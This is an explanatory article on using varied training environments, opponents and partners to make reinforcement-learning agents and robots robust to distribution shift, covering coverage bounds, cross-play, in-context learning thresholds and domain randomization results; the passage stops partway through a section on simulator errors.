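# Diverse training populations as a defense against distribution shift at deployment

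## What is a diverse training population, and what is it meant to guard against?

A diverse training population is a varied collection of environments, opponents or partners on which developers train an AI system. Developers hope the variety will prepare the system for distribution shift, a difference between the conditions it trained in and those it meets after release. Most work on the idea is in reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. Researchers apply the idea to robots, to competitive and cooperative games, and to agents built on language models.

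Even a very small shift can make a trained agent fail. In the Atari game Pong, two paddles bat a ball back and forth, and a player who misses loses the point. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents that already played well and changed the game so that the opponent's paddle stood still after returning the ball, until the ball came back. This should not make the game harder, yet one standard agent, DQN, went from winning by about 19 points to losing by about 15, and another, PPO, went from 18 ahead to 15 behind. A third, IMPALA, slipped only from 9 ahead to 6 ahead. They attribute the failures to agents inferring the ball's height from the position of the opponent's paddle, which worked in training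 because the two moved together. Human volunteers tried one simplified variant of each of 15 Atari games and improved on 13 of them.

Performance can drop at deployment even when an agent hasn't learned a shortcut. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play six Atari games through a robot that pushed a real joystick, then ran the learned policies on a second robot of identical design. Scores fell in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but narrowly missed the ball, which suggests that a tiny difference in timing between the two robots was enough to lower the score.

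### Agents, policies and episodes

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes and acts on its environment and receives a numerical reward. Its policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that chooses actions based on what it has observed. One complete run, such as a game of Pong, is an episode. Training runs many episodes and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward per episode. Only the episodes that occur during training affect the resulting policy. If the opponent's paddle follows the ball in all of them, a policy that relies on the paddle's position scores as well as one that relies on the ball's.

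"Distribution shift" covers several kinds of change. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five places where a shift can begin: the state in which an episode starts, what the agent observes, how the policy's choices become actions, how the environment responds, and how it assigns reward. The motionless opponent in Pong changes how the environment responds, while repainting the paddles would change only what the agent observes. A shift can occur between training and release or develop gradually during use. According to the paper, strong performance under one kind of change does not establish robustness under another, so a claim that a system is "robust to distribution shift" means little unless its makers say which shifts they tested.

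### What developers can vary

Developers can vary features of the environment, such as friction, mass, lighting, sensor delay, and level layout. Much training happens in simulators, and Liu and David (2026) note in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* that simulators often leave out seemingly minor details such as air resistance and sensor delay. Domain randomization, which draws the simulator's properties at random for each episode, is meant to cover that difference between simulation and reality.

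They can also vary the opponents, to guard against a rival who plays unlike any training opponent, perhaps because the rival went looking for a weakness. One way to do this is league training, in which the agent plays against a pool of past and specialised opponents. Or they can vary the partners, to prepare an agent to work with a stranger, human or machine, whose habits differ from those of its training partners.

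The three cases are mathematically similar. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out that other players can be treated as part of the environment's dynamics, though researchers tend to use quite different methods for them. One reason to keep the cases separate is that they differ in who picks the variant. A floor's friction has nothing to do with the agent's weaknesses, whereas an opponent may choose its play to exploit them. A partner shares the agent's goal but can still fail to guess what the agent is about to do.

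An alternative to varied training is to let the system keep learning after release. Javed and colleagues tried this on two games, and play on the new robot improved. But even a system that will keep learning has to be reasonably good at the start, and Kirk and colleagues give two reasons for wanting a policy that works at the first attempt ("zero-shot"). First, current methods often need too much practice, or are too unsafe while practising, to learn on the job. Second, in high-stakes uses, each update may force the developer to repeat an expensive round of checks.

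### Three aims that are easy to confuse

A little notation helps. Let *z* stand for one variant: a floor surface, an opponent, a partner. It stays fixed within an episode and may change between episodes. Training draws *z* from a distribution *p*, and deployment draws it from another distribution, *q*. The score R(policy, *z*) is the total reward that a policy earns on variant *z*, averaged over whatever luck the episode involves. A developer might then want any of these:

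- a good average over *p*, written E[R(policy, *z*)] with *z* ~ *p*;
- a good average over *q*, written E[R(policy, *z*)] with *z* ~ *q*;
- a good worst case, written min R(policy, *z*) over all *z* in some set *Z*.

Training can raise the average over *p* directly, because the developer controls *p* and can sample from it. Users experience the average over *q*, which nobody can sample before release. The worst case over the set *Z* doesn't depend on probabilities, but someone has to decide what belongs in *Z*.

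Suppose a delivery robot works in a yard that may be dry, wet or icy, and is scored on the number of parcels it delivers per hour. In training, each surface turns up equally often. After release, in a cold winter, the yard is icy 80% of the time, dry 10% and wet 10%.

| Policy | Dry | Wet | Icy | Average over *p* | Average over *q* | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 3.5 | 2 |
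| Careful | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.3 | 5 |

A developer who maximises the training average picks the fast policy, which has a minimum of 2 parcels an hour, against 5 for the careful policy. Whether that is a mistake depends on *q*. If dry and wet days share the remaining time equally, the fast policy delivers more parcels as long as the yard is icy less than half the time. A developer who cares about the worst case picks the careful policy whatever the forecast, and the robot then delivers three fewer parcels an hour on every dry or wet day. If the robot meets loose gravel, none of these numbers applies, including the guaranteed minimum of 5.

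The generalisation gap, a measure of robustness, is the average score over *p* minus the average score over *q*. Kirk and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement to the deployment score, since a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero.

The same split separates two traditions in engineering, domain randomization and robust control. Domain randomization chooses the controller with the lowest average cost over a distribution of possible systems, while robust control guards against the worst system in a set and may be overly conservative as a result (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*). *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) draws the same contrast. So ordinary varied training does not aim at the worst case, although people often talk as if it did.

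If a failure carries an unlimited penalty, as when a controller lets a machine's motion grow without bound, even a small probability of that failure makes the average penalty infinite, so a good average already rules out most disasters. Training for a good average can also make a policy too cautious. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a policy that must handle widely different dynamics may favor actions that are safe across the whole range, even on the robot it was designed for.

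### Self-play, best response, exploitability and cross-play

Four more terms describe what happens when the variant *z* is another player.

Self-play means training an agent with or against copies of itself. In one game from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), two players each choose one of ten identical levers, without talking, and earn a point if they choose the same one. An agent that practises with its own copy soon settles on one lever, say the fourth, and then scores 1 every time.

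A best response is the policy that scores highest against one fixed opponent or partner. If an opponent at rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is to always play paper. This policy wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round.

A policy's exploitability is how much less it earns against its best response than perfect play would earn. Perfect play at rock-paper-scissors earns 0 on average, so the rock-heavy player has an exploitability of 0.25. A player who picks each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, because no opponent can average more than 0 against them.

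Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. In the lever game, an agent that learned to pick lever four scores zero with one that learned to pick lever nine, though each gets a perfect score with a copy of itself. If training is equally likely to settle on any lever, the expected cross-play score is 0.1.

*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to compute self-play and cross-play scores. Researchers train the same method several times from different random starting points and put the score of every pairing in a square table. The self-play score is the mean of the diagonal, where each agent is paired with a copy of itself. The cross-play score is the mean of all the other entries. A large gap between the two scores means that the agents rely on arbitrary habits they formed in training. Scores from only a few runs can be misleading.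 If three lever agents happen to settle on levers four, nine and nine, two of the six off-diagonal entries are 1, and the cross-play score is 0.33, more than three times its expected value.

Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, go and poker, yet it fails in the game with ten levers. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) explains why. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, all optimal policies are interchangeable, at least against an optimal opponent, so it does not matter which one training finds. In a cooperative game it can matter, because there may be several equally good ways to divide a joint task, called conventions, and a convention works only if both sides share it. For example, robots that learn by self-play to avoid each other will settle at random on swerving left or right, so a pair from different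 training runs will crash half the time.

### What a fair test needs

A policy tested on its training variants may do well only because it has memorised them. The mildest remedy is to train on one sample of variants from *p* and test on fresh draws from the same source. In Procgen, a suite of video games with randomly generated levels, the standard procedure is to train on 200 levels and test on the generator's full range. Kirk and colleagues note that experimenters who control only the random seed in such suites cannot test how the policy copes with one particular sort of change.

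Testing that requires holding out whole kinds of variant from training. Kirk and colleagues give an example with two physical properties. During training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with friction at 0.7 and gravity at 1 falls within the training range. A test with both at 0.5 is harder, because each value appeared in training but the two never appeared together. Friction of 1.1 and gravity of 1.5 are both outside their training ranges, and Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard methods to handle such entirely unseen values.

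A partner trained with a new random seed is like a new level, while a partner built by someone else is a new kind of partner. Ideally, according to Wolski and colleagues, several independent teams would each implement the method from scratch and then pair the resulting agents. Because this is too expensive, nearly all researchers train one implementation with different seeds.

Robustness to opponents needs a stricter test, since a real adversary can study the finished system. Any adversary in the training population is part of *p*, so the agent has already had a chance to adapt to it. The tester should therefore freeze the agent and train a new opponent against it. As Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) explain in *Approximate Exploitability*, fixing one player's policy turns a two-player game into an ordinary single-agent environment, so standard reinforcement learning can search for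 the best response. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies this method to Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In the three-player version, one learner plays against two frozen copies of Solly, and the learner's average reward per round estimates how exploitable Solly is. Match results against existing rivals are not a substitute, because an agent that always plays rock can beat a whole league of scissors players and still lose to any opponent that plays paper.

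A win by the trained opponent shows that the agent has a real weakness, but a failure to win doesn't show that the agent is sound, because the opponent may have trained too briefly or searched in the wrong places. A learned exploiter only approximates the best response, so its winnings set a lower limit on exploitability. Exploitability alone also doesn't measure how strong an agent is. Timbers and colleagues give the example of a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play, which makes it maximally exploitable, just like a program that always resigns. They therefore suggest also recording how much training the exploiter needed before it started to win.

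## Why would training on many variants help with one never seen?

Varied training can prepare an agent for a new variant in three ways. The first is coverage, where the new variant lies inside the range the agent practised on. The second is invariance, where variety makes shortcuts that work in only some variants unreliable, so the agent learns a rule that works in all of them. The third is adaptation, where an agent with memory learns to work out which variant it is in and adjusts within the episode.

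The delivery robot could benefit from all three mechanisms. It might have practised on wet ground of every depth (coverage). It might have learned to ignore the colour of the paving, because colour predicted grip in only some training yards (invariance). Or it might have learned to test its brakes in the first few metres and drive accordingly (adaptation). Coverage fails when conditions at deployment fall outside the training range, invariance fails when a shortcut works in every training variant, and adaptation fails when the agent has no memory or its first mistake is fatal.

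### The coverage bound

A policy's regret on a variant *z* is the best achievable score on *z* minus the score the policy gets there, so it is never negative. Let *C* be the largest value of *q*(*z*)/*p*(*z*), which measures how much more common any variant is in deployment than in training. Then:

E[regret] over *q* = Σ *q*(*z*) · regret(*z*) = Σ (*q*(*z*)/*p*(*z*)) · *p*(*z*) · regret(*z*) ≤ *C* · Σ *p*(*z*) · regret(*z*) = *C* · E[regret] over *p*

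The inequality replaces every ratio with the largest one, which can only raise the sum because no regret is negative.

In the yard example, each surface has probability 1/3 in training, and ice has probability 0.8 in deployment, so *C* is 2.4. Suppose the best achievable scores are 10 on dry ground, 9 on wet and 5 on ice. The fast policy then has regrets of 0, 0 and 3, which average 1 in training and 2.4 in deployment, so its deployment regret equals the bound. The careful policy has regrets of 3, 3 and 0. Its training average is 2, so the bound is 4.8, but its deployment regret is only 0.6. The bound is exact when all the regret falls on the variant whose share grows most, and can be very loose otherwise.

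The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of varying properties grows. Suppose a simulator draws each of *d* parameters evenly from an interval, and deployment conditions fall evenly within half of each interval. The deployment region fills (1/2)^*d* of the training region, so *C* = 2^*d*, which is 2 for one parameter, 8 for three and 1,024 for ten. With ten parameters, a developer who wants to guarantee an average regret of at most 10 points in deployment must get the training average below about 0.01. Regret would rarely be concentrated entirely in the deployment region. But that region supplies fewer than one training episode in a thousand, so a policy could do badly there and still have a low average regret in training.

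If deployment includes anything outside the training range, such as loose gravel, *p*(*z*) is zero there, *C* is infinite and the guarantee disappears. The same happens with a single real robot whose friction has one exact value, because any exact value on a continuous range has probability zero. A useful bound in that case requires assuming that similar variants give similar scores. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) bases a training method on this assumption. The method approximates how the dynamics and rewards change close to a training variant, then generates artificial data for nearby variants. This works for properties that change smoothly, like friction, but not for a door that is either locked or open.

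### How many training levels are enough?

The bound uses the average regret over *p*, but an agent may achieve low regret on a small sample from *p* just by memorising it. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) measured how large the sample must be to prevent this. In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. A program generates each level from a random seed.

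Each agent trained on a set of between 100 and 16,000 levels, except one that trained on a new level every episode, about 2 million in all. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps. The experiment compared a small three-layer network with a deeper one called IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels completed, averaged over five runs.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
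|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| New level every episode | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks completed nearly every training level but only two thirds of the new ones. The deeper network had almost closed the gap at 4,000 levels, while the small one still had a slight gap at 16,000. The number of levels needed therefore depends on the network, and it also depends on the game. In a maze task, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 128,000 mazes.

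In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment on the 16 games of Procgen, using 100 to 100,000 training levels. Agents overfit small training sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, adding levels beyond some point also raised the training score, which Cobbe and colleagues attribute to easier levels serving as practice for harder ones.

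Another experiment removed the variety by having agents always play the same sequence of levels, moving on after each success and starting over after a failure, roughly as in a classic Atari game. Most became competent at the first several levels. When the levels then came in random order, the results showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. This is evidence for invariance, because a memorised series of moves works every time if level one is always the same, but is almost useless when an episode may use any of 10,000 levels.

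A CoinRun experiment also supports the invariance explanation. Cobbe and colleagues found that covering random patches of the screen with colored rectangles while training on 500 levels improved performance on new levels. The rectangles made the training images less like the test images, so coverage is unlikely to explain the improvement. They probably helped by stopping the agent from relying on any one patch of the screen.

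Training on varied environments removes a shortcut only if the variation makes that shortcut fail. A thousand different court colors wouldn't have stopped the Pong agents from watching the opponent's paddle. Every CoinRun level has its coin at the far right, so adding more levels doesn't penalise an agent that has only learned to run right. The level-count curves also measure only how well a sample of levels represents *p*, not what happens when *q* differs from *p*.

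More recently, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of variety as well as the amount. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, they built a grid world called Banyan, where an agent follows a recipe to combine objects into a goal object. They could separately vary the map, the objects in the recipe, and the recipe's structure, meaning which steps depend on which. They trained agents on one set of tasks, switched to another, and measured how far success dropped at the switch. More variety of any kind shrank the drop toward zero, but only variety in structure clearly helped agents stay good at the old tasks after training on the new ones. Seth and colleagues suggest this is because a new map or new objects leave the order of steps unchanged, while each new structure requires its own order.

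They also found a drawback that the earlier experiments could not have detected, because those experiments tested agents that had stopped learning. Over a sequence of ten task sets, a little variety helped agents learn each new set, but a lot made their success on new tasks level off. The pattern recurred with other learning algorithms, larger networks and a physics-based game. "More levels are better" may therefore be poor advice for a policy that keeps training, even if it is sound for one frozen at release.

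### Why a finite training set rewards adaptation

However many levels an agent trains on, it remains somewhat unsure about new ones. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) show in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this uncertainty changes which policy is best. They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can read a map, or it can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so standard training teaches it to use the map. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, peeking is the better policy, even though it was the worse one in every training zoo.

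After an agent trains on a finite set of environments, many possible environments are still consistent with everything it has seen. Ghosh and colleagues treat testing as if someone picked one of these at random without telling the agent which. The problem is then partially observed even when the screen shows everything, because the agent doesn't know how this environment works. They call this an "epistemic POMDP" (a partially observable Markov decision process whose hidden part comes from the agent's ignorance). They prove that the best policy for this problem also has the highest expected test score if the initial beliefs about possible environments are right. Such a policy generally needs memory, because earlier events in an episode are clues to which environment the agent is in.

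An experiment with pictures of clothing demonstrated the problem. An agent had to name the item, lost a point for each wrong guess, and kept guessing until it was right. A DQN agent kept repeating the same wrong guess. An agent that crossed off its failed guesses did better on new pictures, though both did equally well in training.

Suppose an agent is 80% sure that a picture shows a coat and 20% sure that it shows a shirt, and the episode ends after 20 guesses. If it always says "coat", it makes 0.2 × 20 = 4 wrong guesses on average. If it remembers its mistakes, it can switch to "shirt" after one wrong guess, so it averages 0.2. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities. Here it would say "coat" two thirds of the time and make about 0.8 wrong guesses on average.

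Ghosh and colleagues also tested a method, LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises them for disagreeing with the combined policy. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With 50 mazes, PPO got worse at new mazes during training until it scored below its random starting policy, which did not happen with LEEP. These results support the argument about uncertainty, but they are weak evidence for adaptation, because LEEP's policies choose each action without memory of earlier ones. Procgen is also poorly suited to testing adaptation, because Cobbe and colleagues designed its standard games to need little memory and found that networks with memory scored about the same as those without.

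### How much memory can help

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) quantify the value of memory in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. They assume that the real system matches one of *M* simulators, and that domain randomization over all *M*, each equally likely, finds the policy with the best average score. That policy may use everything that has happened so far in the episode. They bound its regret in the real system.

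The proof compares the trained policy with one that a person could write by hand, which first runs small experiments to identify its simulator and then acts optimally for it. If this handwritten policy has a regret of at most *B* in every simulator, the trained policy's average regret is also at most *B*, because the trained policy has the best average score. Its regrets over the *M* simulators therefore add up to at most *M* × *B*, and since none is negative, no single regret can exceed *M* × *B*. This is the coverage bound with *C* = *M*, because deployment puts all its probability on one simulator, which training drew with probability 1/*M*.

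*B* can be smaller when the simulators are easier to tell apart. If every pair differs by a clear margin somewhere, the regret grows only with a power of the logarithm of the episode's length, *H*. If some are nearly identical, it grows roughly with the square root of *H*, and Chen and colleagues prove that no policy can avoid growth of that order in the worst case. With square-root growth, an episode 100 times as long has about 10 times the total regret and a tenth of the regret per step. A policy without memory cannot identify its simulator, so in the worst case its regret per step does not shrink as episodes get longer.

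These guarantees need strong assumptions:

- The real system is in the training set. For a continuous range, training must also sample systems close to the real one often enough, and scores must change smoothly around it.
- Training finds the truly best policy.
- The agent can get from any state to any other within a bounded expected time. Otherwise an early experiment might do permanent damage, and regret can grow in proportion to *H*. A robot that discovers ice by falling down the stairs has learned too late.

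The bound also rises steeply with the number of simulators. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025), which studies how to fit the randomization to recorded data, gives a tighter bound for distinguishable simulators, but that bound still grows with the cube of their number, so doubling the simulators makes it about eight times as large. Xu and Tran (2026) point out in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* that all the bounds they know of require at least a finite set of actions, while most robot controllers choose from a continuous range. The theory explains why variety and memory work well together, but it can't guarantee how an actual robot will perform.

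If a developer can measure the conditions directly, the agent doesn't need to spend time on experiments to learn them. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for including the environment's properties in the policy's input, because agents trained across varied environments are often suboptimal in individual ones.

### Does training actually produce an agent that adapts?

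Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the best policy. Researchers have studied whether it does, most closely in transformers, the networks behind language models. A transformer can learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. This ability, called in-context learning, is a form of adaptation within an episode.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested how many training tasks a transformer needs before it can handle new ones. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, *w*. The transformer saw up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs *x* and an output *y* equal to *w*·*x* plus some noise, and had to predict each output from its inputs and the earlier examples. During training, *w* came from a fixed list of *M* tasks drawn from a bell-shaped distribution,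 while the test used fresh draws from the same distribution.

They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. One is a memoriser, which averages the *M* training tasks and gives more weight to those that fit the examples. The other is ridge regression, which uses the examples to estimate any *w*, whether or not it appeared in training. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memoriser and did badly on new tasks. Just below a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (16,384 and 32,768), more training on the same tasks made the transformer more like the memoriser. Above it, more training made it more like ridge regression, even though the memoriser would have scored better on the training tasks.

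Coverage alone can't explain this. When Raventós and colleagues raised the length of *w* from 8 to 16 to 32, the threshold only doubled each time, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially. The transformer had learned a method for working out new tasks. But the new tasks came from the same distribution as the old ones, so the experiment does not test a shift from *p* to *q*.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the transition consistently across experimental settings, including a balls-and-urns task and regression, but the cause is less settled. With a fixed training budget, more tasks means fewer examples of each, and *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) presents evidence that this dilution is the real cause. When each of the less common tasks had a fixed share of the data, the model continued to retrieve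 memorised tasks at every task count in the experiment. Wider networks also needed more tasks before they switched.

That is hard to reconcile with Raventós and colleagues, who trained a small transformer four times as long and saw no change in its threshold. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes two thresholds instead of one, which could explain both results. More tasks slow memorising but hardly affect how long the general method takes to form, so beyond the first threshold the general method forms first. Beyond the second, the network probably lacks the capacity to store so many tasks separately.

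If so, generality can be temporary. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives this in a mathematical model where, above a diversity threshold, the general solution appears first and is later replaced by a specialised one. The more diverse the tasks are, the longer the general solution lasts. Raventós and colleagues saw a similar pattern below their threshold, where a small transformer moved toward ridge regression and then away from it. A developer who keeps training on the same variants may therefore lose robustness the system had earlier, so the version to test is the one that will be released.

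### Tasks outside the training range

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested a shift from *p* to *q*. They treated each task as a point on a sphere in ten dimensions and trained transformers only on points within a certain angle of one pole. When that angle was below about 120°, the transformers did well inside the training region and worse outside it. Above about 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, even near the opposite pole. With noisy data, the change came at about 135°.

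The coverage bound is infinite here, so the transformers did better than coverage alone could guarantee. They could do so because they didn't fit the training distribution perfectly. The ideal predictor for the training region would never guess a task outside it. However, the extrapolation is smaller than it sounds, because a 120° cap in ten dimensions already contains about 94% of the sphere's surface. The result is more impressive in three dimensions, where the change came at about the same angle but the cap contains only 75% of the surface.

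Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, prove a related limit for a simplified, one-layer transformer. It can handle any task that combines directions from the training tasks, including combinations that training never produced, but its error grows as a task points away from all of those directions. This result can't fully explain how ordinary transformers behave, because even a narrow cap contains points that combine to give every direction, and Goddard and colleagues found that narrow caps weren't enough. They also list shifts on which transformers failed in other studies: new kinds of input, a changed relation between inputs and outputs, and tasks at right angles to all the training tasks.

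Agents that act in an environment face a harder version of the problem, since they must gather their own examples. *Vintix* (2025) describes an agent trained on 87 control tasks to improve by trial and error without changing its weights. It partly handled some new tasks, reaching 47% of expert performance at unlocking a door and 31% at opening one inward with simulated hands, but it could not yet handle significantly new tasks in general. The regression experiments used far more tasks, tens of thousands, though a robot task and a list of eight numbers are hardly comparable.

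## Does varied training prepare robots for the real world?

Robot developers often train in a simulator, because practice on a real robot is slow and a fall can break it. They therefore know in advance that there will be a distribution shift at deployment, and they commonly prepare for it with domain randomization. This has produced policies that work with real cameras, robot hands and legged robots, but often only after developers had also made the simulator more accurate.

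### How domain randomization works

A developer who uses domain randomization:

1. chooses which properties of the simulator to vary;
2. chooses a range for each property;
3. draws a new value from every range at the start of each episode;
4. trains one policy across all the episodes, aiming for the best average score;
5. runs that policy on the real robot without further training.

The first two steps take the most judgement. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, explain the ranges they chose for Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors. Some of them were:

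| Property | Range in training | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 80–120% of normal | They had weighed the parts, so a narrow range was enough |
| Inertia | 50–150% of normal | They could only estimate it |
| Motor strength | 80–120% of normal | Motors wear out |
| Delay in sensor readings | 0–40 milliseconds | The onboard computer's timing fluctuates |
| Battery voltage | 14.0–16.8 volts | It depends on the charge |
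| Friction with the floor | 0.5–1.25 | Typical of rubber feet on carpet |

These are examples of dynamics randomization, which varies how the robot and its surroundings respond to an action. Visual randomization varies only what the camera shows, such as colours, lighting and viewpoint. A robot that has to pick up a block should ignore the colour of the table, so the colours in training don't have to be realistic. But a walking robot can't ignore the grip of the floor, so the range of grip in training should include the real value.

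### Learning to see from unrealistic images

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. All the training images came from a simulator, and none looked realistic. Every surface had a randomly chosen plain colour, gradient or checker pattern. The lights and the camera moved between images, and up to ten irrelevant objects were also on the table.

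The networks had an average error of about 1.5 cm on 480 real photographs of eight simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. A robot using two of the most accurate networks still picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts on a cluttered table.

They also removed one kind of variety at a time from the training images. Without irrelevant objects, the error on cluttered photographs rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, though it barely changed when the object was alone (1.3 to 1.5 cm). Keeping the camera still raised the error for a lone object to 2.0 cm, and leaving out random image noise made almost no difference. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell sharply if the images used fewer than 1,000 different textures. Each kind of variety mainly protected against the matching kind of change, so a developer can't make up for missing clutter by adding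 more colours.

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, found that randomization made a vision network slightly less accurate in simulation but usable on real images. The network estimated the position and orientation of a cube. Trained without randomization, it misjudged the orientation by 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. With randomization, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

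Varying a simulation's appearance can't supply information that the camera never captured. In *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to join connectors, lift a cube and put a cube in a box, while randomizing the scene's appearance, the camera and the lights. With colour and depth images, the real arm succeeded in 43 of 45 attempts in ordinary conditions and 40 of 45 with dim light, new backgrounds or distracting objects. With colour images alone, it succeeded in 4 of 45 attempts in ordinary conditions and 0 of 45 in the changed ones. Xu, Zhao and colleagues attribute these failures to the difficulty of judging how far the gripper was from its target. Tobin and colleagues had avoided that difficulty by keeping the table at a fixed height.

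### Automatic domain randomization

Choosing ranges by hand can take many rounds of testing on the robot. Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice with a method called automatic domain randomization (ADR), which widens each range as the policy improves. Training begins in a single simulated environment based on measurements of the real robot, so every range starts with zero width. The algorithm then mixes ordinary training episodes with tests at the edges of the ranges:

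1. Pick one property at random, and pick either the upper or the lower end of its range.
2. Set the property to exactly that value, and draw the other properties from their ranges as usual.
3. Run the policy and record how many times it succeeds.
4. After enough tests of the same edge, average the results. If the average is above an upper threshold, move the edge outward by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move the edge inward.

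Suppose friction ranges from 0.9 to 1.1. The algorithm sometimes sets it to 1.1 and counts the policy's successes. The range might then grow to 0.9–1.15 if the policy does well, or shrink to 0.9–1.05 if it does badly. The algorithm adjusts the lower limit separately, and does the same for both limits of every other property.

Akkaya and colleagues used automatic domain randomization (ADR) to train a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software computed the moves, so the policy only had to turn the cube over, rotate its top face and avoid dropping it. In most experiments, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. After the policy had trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience, the hand solved a real cube, although the policy had never practised on one.

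They compared methods on a simpler task, in which the hand turned a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time. Each policy had 500 trials in simulation and ten on the real hand. The table converts their measure of variety into the average width of the ranges, scaled so that the manually chosen ranges have an average width of 1.

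| Policy | Average width of ranges | Mean successes, simulation | Mean successes, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges | 1 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, small | 0.6 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| ADR, medium | 1.2 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| ADR, large | 1.6 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, extra large | 1.9 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| ADR, largest | 2.1 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the hand-chosen ranges and "ADR, large", because both policies trained for about 13.8 days with the same settings. The policy with hand-chosen ranges did slightly better in simulation, where the test used those same ranges. On the real hand, it achieved only 2.7 successes against 13.3 for the ADR policy, so choosing by simulated score would have meant picking the worse policy.

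The rest of the table is weaker evidence that wider ranges are better. The small, medium and large policies are snapshots from a single training run, so the ones with wider ranges had also trained for longer. The top two also had more computing power. With only ten real trials per policy and standard errors of about 4, the difference between 13.3 and 16.0 could easily be chance.

A policy trained with manually chosen ranges can perform much worse when the robot or its surroundings change. In earlier work, the same team tuned its ranges manually, and the resulting policy averaged 18.8 successes. After the team modified the robot hand and its surroundings, the same policy averaged 4.0.

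Akkaya and colleagues credit ADR's success to the policy adapting within each episode, and they report clear signs that their policy, which had memory, did this. Widening the ranges gradually also speeds up training. When they trained new policies on fixed ranges from the start, wider ranges took longer to learn.

A more recent system, DrEureka, uses a language model to choose the ranges and write the reward. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a review of 232 works, reports that DrEureka's choices match those of human designers.

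### Effects missing from the simulator

Randomization varies the numbers in a simulator's equations, which doesn't help much if the equations are wrong. Tan and colleagues ran into this problem with the Minitaur robot. Their policy learned a slow walk in a standard physics simulator, but the real robot fell over immediately.

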